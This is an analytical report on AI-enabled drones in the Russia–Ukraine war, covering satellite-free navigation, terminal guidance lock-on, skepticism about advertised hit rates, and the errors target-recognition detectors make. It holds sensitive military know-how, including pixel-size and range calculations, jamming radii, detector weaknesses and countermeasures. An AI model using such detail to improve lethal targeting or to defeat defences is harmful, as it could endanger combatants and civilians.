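Shield AI began testing the pairing in Ukraine in September 2025 and expected it to be operational by the end of that year, according to Rozouvan (2025) in *DSEI 2025*. The V-BAT itself needed eight months of changes in 2024 before it passed Ukraine's jamming tests. The company reported more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), which is real combat use but a small sample.

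Much of the difficulty lies outside the matching software. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes Brian Streem, chief executive of Vermeer, which makes drones for Ukraine that navigate by terrain images, as saying that matching is "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". His examples include pressure sensors, flight controllers and the software that combines sensor readings. The figure of 35 is probably not an exact count, but failures compound across parts as they do along the kill chain. If 35 independent parts each worked on 99 percent of flights, they would all work together on only about 70 percent.

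### Tyuvik and the newer Gerans

Russia has put similar navigation into production, but almost nothing is public about how well it works. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in May 2025. Its autopilot is meant to work without satellites or a link to the pilot, and Russian drone experts claim that it uses stored maps and image recognition. An operator still sets the target. There is no published count of how many Tyuviks reach the target area.

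The evidence is better for the Geran family, Russia's long-range attack drones, because Ukraine can examine the wreckage. The original Geran was a Russian-made version of the Iranian Shahed, and newer models have jet engines. Ukrainska Pravda's *New Russian Geran-5 attack drone can fly up to 950 km* (2026) reports that when Ukrainian military intelligence described the jet-powered Geran-5 in January 2026, it listed inertial sensors and a satellite antenna designed to resist jamming. By October, the same agency had found an optical system called Susanin on upgraded Geran-4s and on a new version of the Geran-5.

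Kryzhanivska (2026) explains the method in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*. Planners choose checkpoints along the route and load images of them before launch. The drone flies between checkpoints on its other sensors and corrects its course when the camera's view matches a stored image. If there is no match, it continues to the next checkpoint. It makes a last correction shortly before the target. Russian sources claim an accuracy of "a few metres". That is plausible for a good final match in daylight, but it doesn't show how often the drone gets one.

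A missed checkpoint can make the next one harder to use. At its cruising speed of about 450 km/h, the Geran-5 covers 75 km in ten minutes, and the sensor error in the earlier table would put it 1.8 km off course by then. From a height of 1 km, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 1.2 km wide, so its view would not overlap the strip along the planned route. Planners can store images of a wider area, but these contain more places for a false match.

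Russia also seems to be trying to reduce inertial drift. h.ua's *Росія розробляє оптичну та магнітну навігацію для дронів і ракет* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found that upgraded Geran-4s carry a magnetometer, in effect an electronic compass, that reduces gyroscope drift. A heading error of one degree puts a drone 1.7 km off course over 100 km. Russia is also studying whether drones could find their position from local variations in the Earth's magnetic field, which would require detailed magnetic maps.

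Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says in NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* that electronic warfare does not affect a drone flying by terrain images, and that ordinary Google imagery is enough for basic orientation. He is right about jamming, but weather and darkness do affect such drones. Kryzhanivska describes Susanin as designed mainly for daytime and nearly useless over water, snowfields and steppe. This limits its use in Ukraine, which has a good deal of steppe and gets snow every winter.

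The daytime limit may help explain recent raids. Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight over 48 hours. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who believes Russia is using the raids to calibrate its optical guidance. He may be right, but Russia may simply be attacking when the cameras work. Camera-guided drones may also come to operate at night. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports a warning that Ukraine may have to switch off road lighting if they attack in large numbers after dark, presumably because lit roads would make good landmarks.

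### More mature than finding a target

Navigation without satellites is more mature than most of the later steps in the kill chain. Cruise missiles such as the American Tomahawk have navigated by matching images of the ground for decades, and the equipment is now cheap enough for expendable drones. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian drones already use terrain matching both near the front and for deep strikes into Russia. The same article, based on more than a dozen interviews, found no drone that could reliably search for, identify and attack targets without a person. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* likewise concludes that today's drones cannot consistently complete whole missions on complex battlefields without human control.

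Navigation is easier than identifying targets. Roads and rivers stay in place and aren't concealed, whereas tank crews try to hide their vehicles. Planners can also choose a route over good landmarks. At a reasonable height, a drone has few obstacles to avoid, unlike a ground robot crossing rough terrain. Navigation errors are also easier to correct, because a drone that misses one landmark can recover at the next, while a strike on the wrong vehicle can't be undone.

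Maturity varies with conditions, however. By day, over varied land and with recent images, the measured errors of roughly 5 to 15 metres are small enough for many fixed targets. Low flight, darkness, bad weather and featureless ground remain serious problems, and some settings are still at the trial stage. Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), for instance, describes US Navy tests of drones landing on a moving ship. The evidence also has a large gap, because neither side publishes how many drones set out without satellite navigation and how many reached the right place. The strike rates that CSIS attributes to autonomous navigation don't fill this gap, because they don't separate reaching the target area from hitting the target.

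A 10-metre error hardly matters against a large fuel depot but is enough to miss a truck, which may also have driven off since the planner entered its position.

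## Final approach to a target that a person has chosen

To hit a target as small and mobile as a truck, a drone has to steer by the truck itself rather than by a map position. Once a person has marked the truck, terminal guidance does this using the drone's own camera.

### From the pilot's mark to impact

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other manufacturers' drones. The pilot launched the drone and flew it manually toward a black SUV. He placed a square cursor over the SUV, which opened a magnified view in the corner of his screen, and selected "pixel lock". Then he lifted his hands from the controller, and the drone dived at the moving car. He took control back just before impact because the car had a driver.

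After the lock, the software finds the marked object in the newest video frame and turns its position in the picture into steering, many times a second. Steering is harder when the target is a truck crossing the drone's path. A drone that always points straight at the truck ends up chasing it from behind, so the software has to aim ahead of it.

Neither task needs the pilot's radio link. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so if the pilot locks on from 500 metres, the software takes over before the drone reaches the worst of the jamming. Onboard software also avoids the link's delay. CSIS lists delays of two to three seconds among pilots' problems, and a truck at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres in that time.

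If the link survives, the pilot may still be able to adjust the aim. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, allows small corrections during the dive. It also has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, so the pilot can look for a target on the far side.

Handing over early also leaves more time for the link to drop, after which nobody can call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the truck. At 60 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 30 seconds and the last 2,000 metres in two minutes. NORDA had extended its lock from 400 to 2,000 metres by summer 2025.

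### A patch of pixels or a recognised object

The simplest tracking software stores the patch of the image under the cursor and looks for the closest match in the next frame. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking in a good ordinary camera.

The patch changes quickly as the drone closes in. In a picture 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a 6-metre truck is about 4 pixels long at 500 metres and 38 pixels long at 50 metres. The software therefore has to keep updating its stored patch, and each update can include a little of the hedge behind the truck. If enough of these small errors accumulate, the drone follows the hedge instead of the truck.

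More advanced software uses a neural network trained on pictures of vehicles, people and other objects. The network finds everything in the frame that resembles a vehicle, and the software follows the one closest to where the marked vehicle should be. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told Kyiv Independent that this was among the biggest changes in his product, because software that tracks only pixels loses its target among shadows and tree lines. The network can only recognize a vehicle that covers enough pixels in the image, and four are too few. A lens with a narrower view makes the vehicle cover more pixels, but a truck that turns sharply leaves the frame sooner.

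The two methods tend to fail in different situations.

| Situation | Following a patch of pixels | Following a recognised object |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow falls across the truck | Often fails, because the brightness changes | Usually holds, because the outline remains |
| The truck passes behind trees | The lock may stay on the trees | Can resume on the far side after a short gap |
| A similar truck drives alongside | Can jump across if the two overlap | Can switch trucks, since both fit the class |
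| The truck turns sharply | The stored side view no longer matches | Usually still a "truck", but perhaps not where the software expects it |
| The target is a wall or a dugout entrance | Works if the patch has enough contrast | May fail if the training images had nothing like it |

Products often combine the two. CSIS reports that in The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm tracks the target while a separate neural network keeps correcting the target's outline.

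Vehicles that look like the target cause the most serious errors, because the drone then hits another vehicle instead of an empty field. If the marked truck disappears behind a barn and a civilian van comes out on the other side, the software may follow the van, which no person selected. NORDA's test didn't cover this case, because it used a single slow car in daylight, with no traffic, parked cars, branches or power lines in the way. In those conditions, the driver tried for half an hour to lose the drone and couldn't.

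Precision is also limited. CSIS found that VGI-9 could get a drone to a tank but not reliably to the tank's weak point. ZIR System claims a precision of about 90 cm for its module, which is enough to hit a truck but not an open hatch. This helps explain why the pilots Watling interviewed in 2025 preferred to steer by hand while they still had video.

### From short-range drones to supply roads

Ukrainian developers started work on this software in mid-2023, according to Trench Art (2026), Axe's newsletter. In early 2024 it still didn't work on small, cheap drones. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports that Russia had introduced a similar feature on its Lancet attack drone and then apparently abandoned it. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the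 drones it bought in 2025.

It probably fell well short. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025, and X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, had delivered more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons, according to DroneXL (2026). Together these equal only about 3 percent of the FPV drones Ukraine used that year, based on Molloy's figure of 200,000 a month. Other makers add to the total, such as The Fourth Law, whose TFL-1 module reached roughly 20 brigades, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones in late 2025, but The New York Times found fully piloted drones "far more abundant" at the end of the year.

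Larger orders followed in 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, reports that in July two companies began delivering 50,000 German-funded FPV drones with terminal guidance. At the 2025 rate of use, that is only about a week's supply. By September, more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026). RBC-Ukraine reported in August that the defence ministry wants every frontline drone to eventually have machine vision and AI.

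Fixed-wing drones came next. At the time of the CSIS study, operators still did most of the final steering on the Lyutyi, the long-range drone used in many of Ukraine's refinery strikes. Axe dates the first sustained use of AI-guided "middle-strike" drones to spring 2026, when they began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front. The roads these convoys used had been fairly safe because FPV drones could not reach them and each launch of the scarcer long-range drones took days to plan. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, doubts that Russia can solve the problem by moving its depots back, because the trucks would still have to use lightly guarded roads.

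The best-documented of these drones is the Hornet, a cheap foam aircraft made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The company's earlier names include Project Eagle and Swift Beat. For *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew of the Omega special forces unit. When the crew spots a military vehicle, the operator confirms the attack and places a cursor on the vehicle, and the software then completes the attack. The Hornet can also detect targets by itself, but on these missions a person confirmed each one. Confirming targets this way requires a link to the drone deep behind the front, and the drone appears to use a radio network boosted by Starlink, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026).

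A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September 2026, most of them with AI guidance. The figure doesn't indicate how many hit anything.

### Interceptors

Interceptors are drones that ram or blow up other drones, mainly Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. A target is easier to track against the plain sky than against a village. But Shaheds are fast, and newer ones manoeuvre to avoid interception, so a pilot with delayed video has little time to correct a mistake.

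In late 2025, Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI, unlike Merops, an interceptor from Schmidt's company. By August 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that some interceptors carried systems that helped the operator lock on to an aerial target and stay locked on.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said Merops had a hit rate as high as 95 percent, according to DroneXL. "As high as" suggests a best result, not an average. Kyiv Post's *AI drones from Ex-Google CEO help Ukraine down Russian Shaheds* cites military sources who credited the company's drones with about 90 percent of the Shaheds shot down by drones. That figure is a share of successful interceptions, not a hit rate. An interceptor that missed nine times out of ten could still have 90 percent of the kills if it flew often enough.

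### Where the fourfold claim comes from

The most striking figure for attacks on ground targets comes from Azhnyuk, whose company sells its module for roughly $70. He told Kyiv Independent that, in one brigade's preliminary results, the module had raised the drones' hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. In a press release covered by Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, he claimed a two- to fourfold improvement across several brigades, so that brigade's result is at the top of the company's own range.

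Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study is usually cited for the claim that the software raises success rates three- to fourfold. But the study's reported rates, 10–20 percent without the software and 70–80 percent with it, imply a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. The study does not give the number of launches.

The size of the gain also depends on the skill of the pilot the software replaces. Operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions mostly succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. A 75 percent success rate is 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as theirs. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent she suspects that marketing drives much of the discussion of AI in Ukrainian drones.

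### Reaching the target area comes first

A drone has to get close enough to lock on before terminal guidance can help. The chance of a hit is therefore a product:

P(hit) = P(reaches the target area) × P(hits, once there)

A drone's overall hit rate is the chance that it reaches the area and finds a target, multiplied by the chance that it then hits. The first chance depends on take-off, weather, batteries and jamming on the way. Terminal guidance mainly improves the second. If 60 percent of drones get far enough to attack, and the software raises their hit rate from 40 to 80 percent, the overall rate doubles from 24 to 48 percent, still far below an advertised 80 percent.

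The same formula can be used to check the 80 percent claim. If the brigade counted every launch, at least 80 percent of its drones must have reached the target area, and if only 80 percent did, every one of those must have hit. That is possible in a quiet sector with good equipment, but the figure more likely leaves out some of the drones lost on the way.

Jajcay reports that his team succeeded in 43 percent of sorties and that roughly 10 of every 53 drones that hit the target failed to explode. If software had prevented every other kind of failure, including dead batteries, the team would still have succeeded only about 81 percent of the time, not quite double its actual rate.

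### Trials and front-line counts

Few of the published hit rates come with a number of attempts.

| System | Reported hit rate | Attempts | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, one brigade | 80%, up from 20% | Not given | Maker |
| TFL-1, first trial launches | 100% | 10 | Test data in press reports |
| Bumblebee, a short-range drone from Schmidt's company | Over 70% | Not given | Maker's sales pamphlet |
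| HX-2, trials outside Ukraine | At or near 100% | Not given | Maker |
| HX-2, at the front | 36% | 14 | Ukrainian document |
| Virtus, October 2025 trials | 0% | 4 | *Financial Times* |

None of the known samples is larger than 14. The best result appears to be ten hits in ten TFL-1 launches, which RBC-Ukraine reports from an article in *Le Monde*. A module with a true hit rate of 74 percent would match that in about one of every 20 sets of ten launches.

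The HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, has a much lower reported hit rate in combat than in trials. Helsing reports trial hit rates "close to or at 100 percent" in Germany, Britain and Kenya, according to Europarabct. A Ukrainian document recorded five hits in 14 deployments at the front. Militarnyi, citing the German newspaper *Die Welt*, lists unstable video and limited target acquisition among the causes of the failures and attributes few of them to Russian air defences.

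Only 25 percent of HX-2 drones took off successfully in one Ukrainian unit's tests, according to a German defence ministry presentation described in BB.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026). If that rate was typical, at most 25 percent could have hit their targets, even with flawless terminal guidance. Jamming near the front also cut the links to operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

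Helsing denies that take-off failures were frequent and objects that the front-line sample is too small. The sample is small, and five hits in 14 are consistent with a true hit rate of about 13 to 65 percent, but even the top of that range is far below 100 percent. The drone may have improved since then, and DW reported in mid-2026 that Helsing was supplying thousands of them to Ukraine.

Virtus, made by Helsing's German rival Stark, missed all four targets in British and German trials in October 2025. By December, Germany's top general was citing hit probabilities above 90 percent for both Virtus and the HX-2, according to DroneXL. Stark could have fixed a software fault in those two months, but a different test could also explain much of the change.

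The most useful independent test so far took place in Ukraine in 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes it in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven companies flew the same scenario, in which each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a company had to hit the vehicle at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven did.

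This is good evidence that the technology works against moving vehicles and no longer depends on one or two exceptional companies, but it is weaker evidence of the exact hit rate. A module that hits 70 percent of the time would pass such a test nearly four times in five, and one that hits 50 percent of the time would pass it half the time. The ministry also did not mention jamming, smoke or camouflage in its account.

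Accounts from users are mixed. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* quotes a brigade commander praising TFL-1, but the praise appears in a company announcement and includes no numbers. Technicians in the Khartia Brigade, one of Ukraine's most technically advanced units, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

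Okunev's Hornet crew reports the largest gains. Their unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week. The unit's deputy commander for drones attributes this partly to better tactics, experience and intelligence. The Hornet is also cheap enough to launch almost continuously. A crew that launches seven times as many drones at the same accuracy will hit about seven times as many trucks, so an increase in strikes doesn't by itself show that accuracy improved. This also applies to the defence ministry's statement that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold between January and September 2026, when the number of guided drones was also growing fast.

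The choice of targets also affects hit rates. A lone truck on an open road in daylight suits both the camera and the software, so a commander with only a few guided drones will save them for such targets. Their hit rate will then look better than that of the ordinary drones, which are left to attack dugouts and tree lines. If commanders instead save guided drones for heavily jammed targets, their hit rate can look worse. Without a record of which drone went to which target, it is hard to tell how large either effect is.

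### Why the gain is probably real

The data are poor, but the improvement is probably more than marketing. Jamming was the largest cause of failure in Jajcay's statistics, and terminal guidance removes the need for a link where jamming is strongest. The New York Times recounts an attack on a building near the village of Borysivka in which Russian jammers stopped two piloted drones. The third drone, a Bumblebee, lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with terminal guidance working despite jamming.

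Russian behaviour supports the same conclusion, and Russian soldiers have no interest in helping Ukraine's suppliers. According to Okunev, they have posted mobile air-defence groups along supply roads and painted trucks in black and white stripes to confuse the Hornet's software. The crew says it welcomes the paint, and bold stripes might well make a truck easier to track, but a crew that was having trouble with them would be unlikely to tell a journalist.

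For an average crew under moderate jamming, an overall gain of one and a half to two times fits this evidence better than a fourfold one. An expert with clear video may gain nothing. The gain could be much larger where jammers stop nearly every piloted drone, or where the pilots are beginners. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

The software can be worth buying even if it brings less than a fourfold gain. Adding a $70 module to a $500 sortie raises the cost by 14 percent, so Jajcay's team would have broken even if its success rate had risen from 43 to 49 percent.

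## How a machine recognises targets, and the errors it makes

Terminal guidance starts with a person marking a target. Without that mark, the software has to find objects in sensor images and assign them to classes such as tank, truck or person. This task is called target recognition, and it is harder than following an object that someone has already picked out.

### From camera image to labelled box

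Developers train a neural network on a large collection of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named its class. They continue until the network's own boxes and names match the human ones. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL in June 2026 that the algorithm learns for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. Developers don't tell it that tanks have tracks and a turret. If nearly all the trucks in the training images are forest green, the network may come to rely on that colour to recognise trucks.

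In flight, the network turns each video frame into a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.83". The software drops every box that scores below a set threshold and reports the rest. The score may not be the actual chance that the object is a truck. Developers can check this on test images, where about 83 of every 100 boxes marked "truck, 0.83" should contain trucks. On images unlike those used in training, the scores often don't match how often the network is right, and it can give a wrong answer a high score.

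A distant target is harder to recognise because it covers fewer pixels. A camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 1.15 times as wide as its distance from the scene (2 × tan 30°). The table shows how long a 6-metre vehicle, seen from the side, appears in an image 640 pixels wide.

| Distance | Width of the strip in view | Length of the vehicle in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 115 m | 33 pixels |
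| 200 m | 231 m | 17 pixels |
| 500 m | 577 m | 7 pixels |
| 1 km | 1,155 m | 3 pixels |

At 17 pixels, the vehicle still has a rough shape, but at 3 it could just as well be a shed or a haystack. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The vehicle would span only 7 pixels at that distance, which would explain why.

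A better camera helps a great deal. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide and its view is 24 degrees, the same vehicle is about 27 pixels long at 1 km. But at that distance the camera covers a strip only 425 metres wide, so the drone is more likely to fly past its target, and the onboard computer has several times as many pixels to process.

### Missed targets and false alarms

A detector can miss a target or report one that is not there (a false alarm). Raising the threshold for reporting a target reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

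Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicle-like objects, such as cars, tractors, sheds and wrecks, of which 50 are military vehicles. At a medium threshold, its detector reports 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly reports 5 percent of the other 950 objects, giving 45 correct reports and about 48 wrong ones. The other rows show what the same detector might do at a lower threshold (98 percent detection, 20 percent false alarms) and a higher one (60 percent and 0.5 percent).

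| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Military vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | 190 | 21% |
| Medium | 45 | 5 | 48 | 49% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 5 | 86% |

The best threshold depends on what happens to the reports. If a person checks each one, the low threshold works well, because the person reviews 239 pictures instead of 1,000 and the detector misses only one vehicle. If the drone attacks whatever it reports, it aims about one attack in seven at the wrong object even at the high threshold, and about one in two at the medium threshold. A manufacturer could still fairly describe this detector as 90 to 95 percent accurate.

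Many of the reports are wrong because other objects outnumber military vehicles by 19 to 1. The share of objects that are real targets, called the base rate, can matter more than the quality of the detector. In a vehicle park where 500 of the 1,000 objects are military, the medium threshold gives 450 correct reports and 25 wrong ones. On a road where only 10 of the 1,000 are military, it gives 9 correct reports and about 50 wrong ones. In the original example, with detection still at 90 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent for 95 percent of reports to be correct.

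A detector can therefore look much better in a test on a military range, where almost every vehicle is a target, than it would on a public road. Base rates are also a good reason for caution with long-range drones. According to the Kyiv Independent, there was no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because they spend too much time over Russian cities and civilians.

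Software can reduce false alarms by requiring the same identification in several frames in a row. This filters out brief errors, such as a shadow that resembles a truck for a tenth of a second. It helps much less when a combine harvester resembles an armoured vehicle from the drone's angle, because the harvester will look the same in the next 30 frames.

### What it is, whose it is, and whether anyone may attack it

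Telling a vehicle from a person is the easiest of the tasks that people call target recognition. Telling whose side the vehicle or person is on is harder, and judging whether an attack would be lawful is harder still. In late 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that software could distinguish a tank from a human "but not more than that". Nobody had solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

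Vehicles are hard to assign to a side because Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank and capture vehicles from each other. De Cubber mentions the "Z" that Russian forces paint on their vehicles as an obvious cue for an algorithm, but a crew can paint over it in a few minutes. Commanders can instead use location and treat every military vehicle beyond a certain line as hostile. That can work well far behind the front, but it works badly where the two armies are mixed, and it doesn't help identify civilians.

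A target's appearance often doesn't show whether attacking it is lawful. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have put them out of action, and on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. A wounded soldier lying in a field may look the same from above as one taking aim. A civilian truck full of shells may be a lawful target, while a military ambulance of the same size and colour is not.

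People sometimes work out which side soldiers are on by provoking a reaction, as happened near Pokrovsk in January 2025. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his Ukrainian command post did not know who held a certain trench. Knowing that Russian forces were listening, he made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker to check, along with a third who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner. A good detector would have correctly reported three people, but the soldiers' reaction to the call revealed which side they were on. An attack on all three would probably have killed the prisoner too.

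Later accounts suggest progress mainly on the easiest task, which is recognising types of object rather than which side they belong to. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), published in late October, describes a drone from The Fourth Law whose network recognises vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. The company's head of testing says that people select the target, and Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. However, LB.ua reports that the Russian drone that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026 had chosen its own target.

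### Conditions that differ from the training images

A detector's accuracy usually falls when the images it processes in use differ from those it was trained on, a difference engineers call domain shift. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, lists road layout, vehicle type, lighting, camera angle and resolution among the causes. In war, smoke, camouflage nets and cages welded over vehicles also change the images.

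Height alone can make a machine worse at recognising targets. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that one older detector lost half of its performance when researchers moved it from ordinary photographs to drone images, and another lost 30 percent.

The most relevant measurements on military vehicles come from European defence companies and institutes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames. The footage showed people, civilian cars and Soviet-designed armour such as the T-72, some of it behind trees or in snow and rain. None of the detectors had trained on this footage, which is not public. The detectors only had to tell vehicles from people, so tanks and vans were in the same class.

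The researchers scored each detector by average precision. They lowered its confidence threshold step by step, recording what share of the real objects it found and what share of its reports were correct. They then averaged the share of correct reports over all levels of the share of objects found. A detector that finds every object without a false alarm scores 100 percent. They counted a report as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

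The best detector scored 29.3 percent. The team also trained each model further on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities, and retested it. These are the scores for four of the models, in percent.

| Model | From the air, as published | From the air, after extra training | From the ground, as published | From the ground, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (large) | 13.4 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 14.7 |
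| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| RT-DETR (largest) | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

After the extra training, every model performed better on views from the air but worse on views from the ground, where YOLO11 lost more than half of its score. Updating a detector for one set of conditions can therefore cause domain shift in conditions it used to handle.

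The models did worst on small objects seen from the air, meaning objects that cover an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels. No model reached 10 percent on them under a stricter version of the score, which counts only boxes that fit the object more closely. With the 640-pixel camera in the earlier example, a vehicle 6 metres long and 3 metres high counts as small until the drone is about 75 metres away, or four to five seconds from impact at 60 km/h.

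These scores are not hit rates, and they somewhat understate how useful the detectors would be. Liezenga and colleagues point out that some boxes failed only because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a soldier. An army would also train its detector on military images, and the study's main conclusion is that this is still necessary. The results are best read as showing what a developer can get from free software and civilian data. That is a realistic starting point in Ukraine, where much of the visual AI relies on open-source software such as YOLOv8, according to the Kyiv Independent.

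Developers have partial remedies. Fang and colleagues used generative AI to make labelled aerial images resembling the new area, which improved average precision by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original area alone. Software can also check for domain shift during use and warn that the detector may be unreliable. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that such warnings should be judged by their speed as well as their accuracy. A warning that takes ten seconds is still useful on a search-and-rescue flight, but it comes too late for a drone diving from 100 metres at 60 km/h, which reaches its target in six seconds.

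### Thermal images and larger models

Thermal cameras show heat, so they work in the dark and paint has little effect on them. But their images lack much of what a detector learned to use in ordinary pictures, such as colour and markings. Thermal images also vary widely. A truck with a warm engine on a cold night looks unlike the same truck parked in the afternoon sun. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds substantial domain shifts both between collections of infrared drone images and within them. Suitable military images are also scarce. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) notes that one public set of military drone pictures leaves out thermal and night-time scenes.

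Larger models might narrow the gap, since they have been trained on far more pictures. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can in principle recognise an object from a description without special training. In the European test, bigger models generally beat smaller ones. YOLO-World, which was trained partly on captioned pictures and accepts class names as text, scored 27.1 percent overall. That was the best score in the YOLO family, but only a few points above the other YOLO models, and YOLO-World is still small by current standards.

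Results on thermal images are worse. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava and Goel, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. The models consistently failed at reasoning about temperature and did worse when the researchers changed the colours that stood for hot and cold. Further training helped only marginally. The questions were general, not about military targets, and models newer than the February 2026 paper may well do better. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), a feasibility study on radar images of military vehicles, leaves questions beyond the model's training to future work.

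Even if the largest models closed the gap, a small drone could not carry the computers they run on.

### Poor footage and small computers

Ukraine probably has more drone footage of combat than any other country, but Bondar says most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. Their pictures are blurred and noisy, and jamming adds streaks. A network trained on this footage learns to recognise a tank as it appears through a bad camera. This is useful if the drone carries the same kind of camera, but the footage lacks fine details that might distinguish one vehicle type from another.

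The volume of drone footage is a problem because people have to sort and label it. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of it for training, which is 1.8 billion images at one frame per second. Developers told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling data can be among the most expensive parts of the work. The footage is also likely to be one-sided, because pilots film what they have noticed. A well-hidden tank that nobody spotted is either missing from the collection or unlabelled.

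The trained model has to run on the drone itself, because autonomy is most valuable when jamming has cut the link and the drone cannot send its video to a data centre. According to Euromaidan Press, developers compress their models to run on cheap single-board computers. A more powerful computer weighs more, drains the battery faster and leaves less room for explosives, and it is destroyed on the drone's first successful flight. Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told NPR that his AI is very different from the kind that runs in data centres or drives a Tesla.

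A slow computer also causes errors. If it takes a fifth of a second to process each frame, an FPV drone at 60 km/h moves 3 metres between results, and an interceptor closing on its target at 300 km/h moves 17 metres. Developers can speed up processing by shrinking the image, but reducing a 1,920-pixel image to 640 pixels also reduces a vehicle 27 pixels long to 9 pixels.

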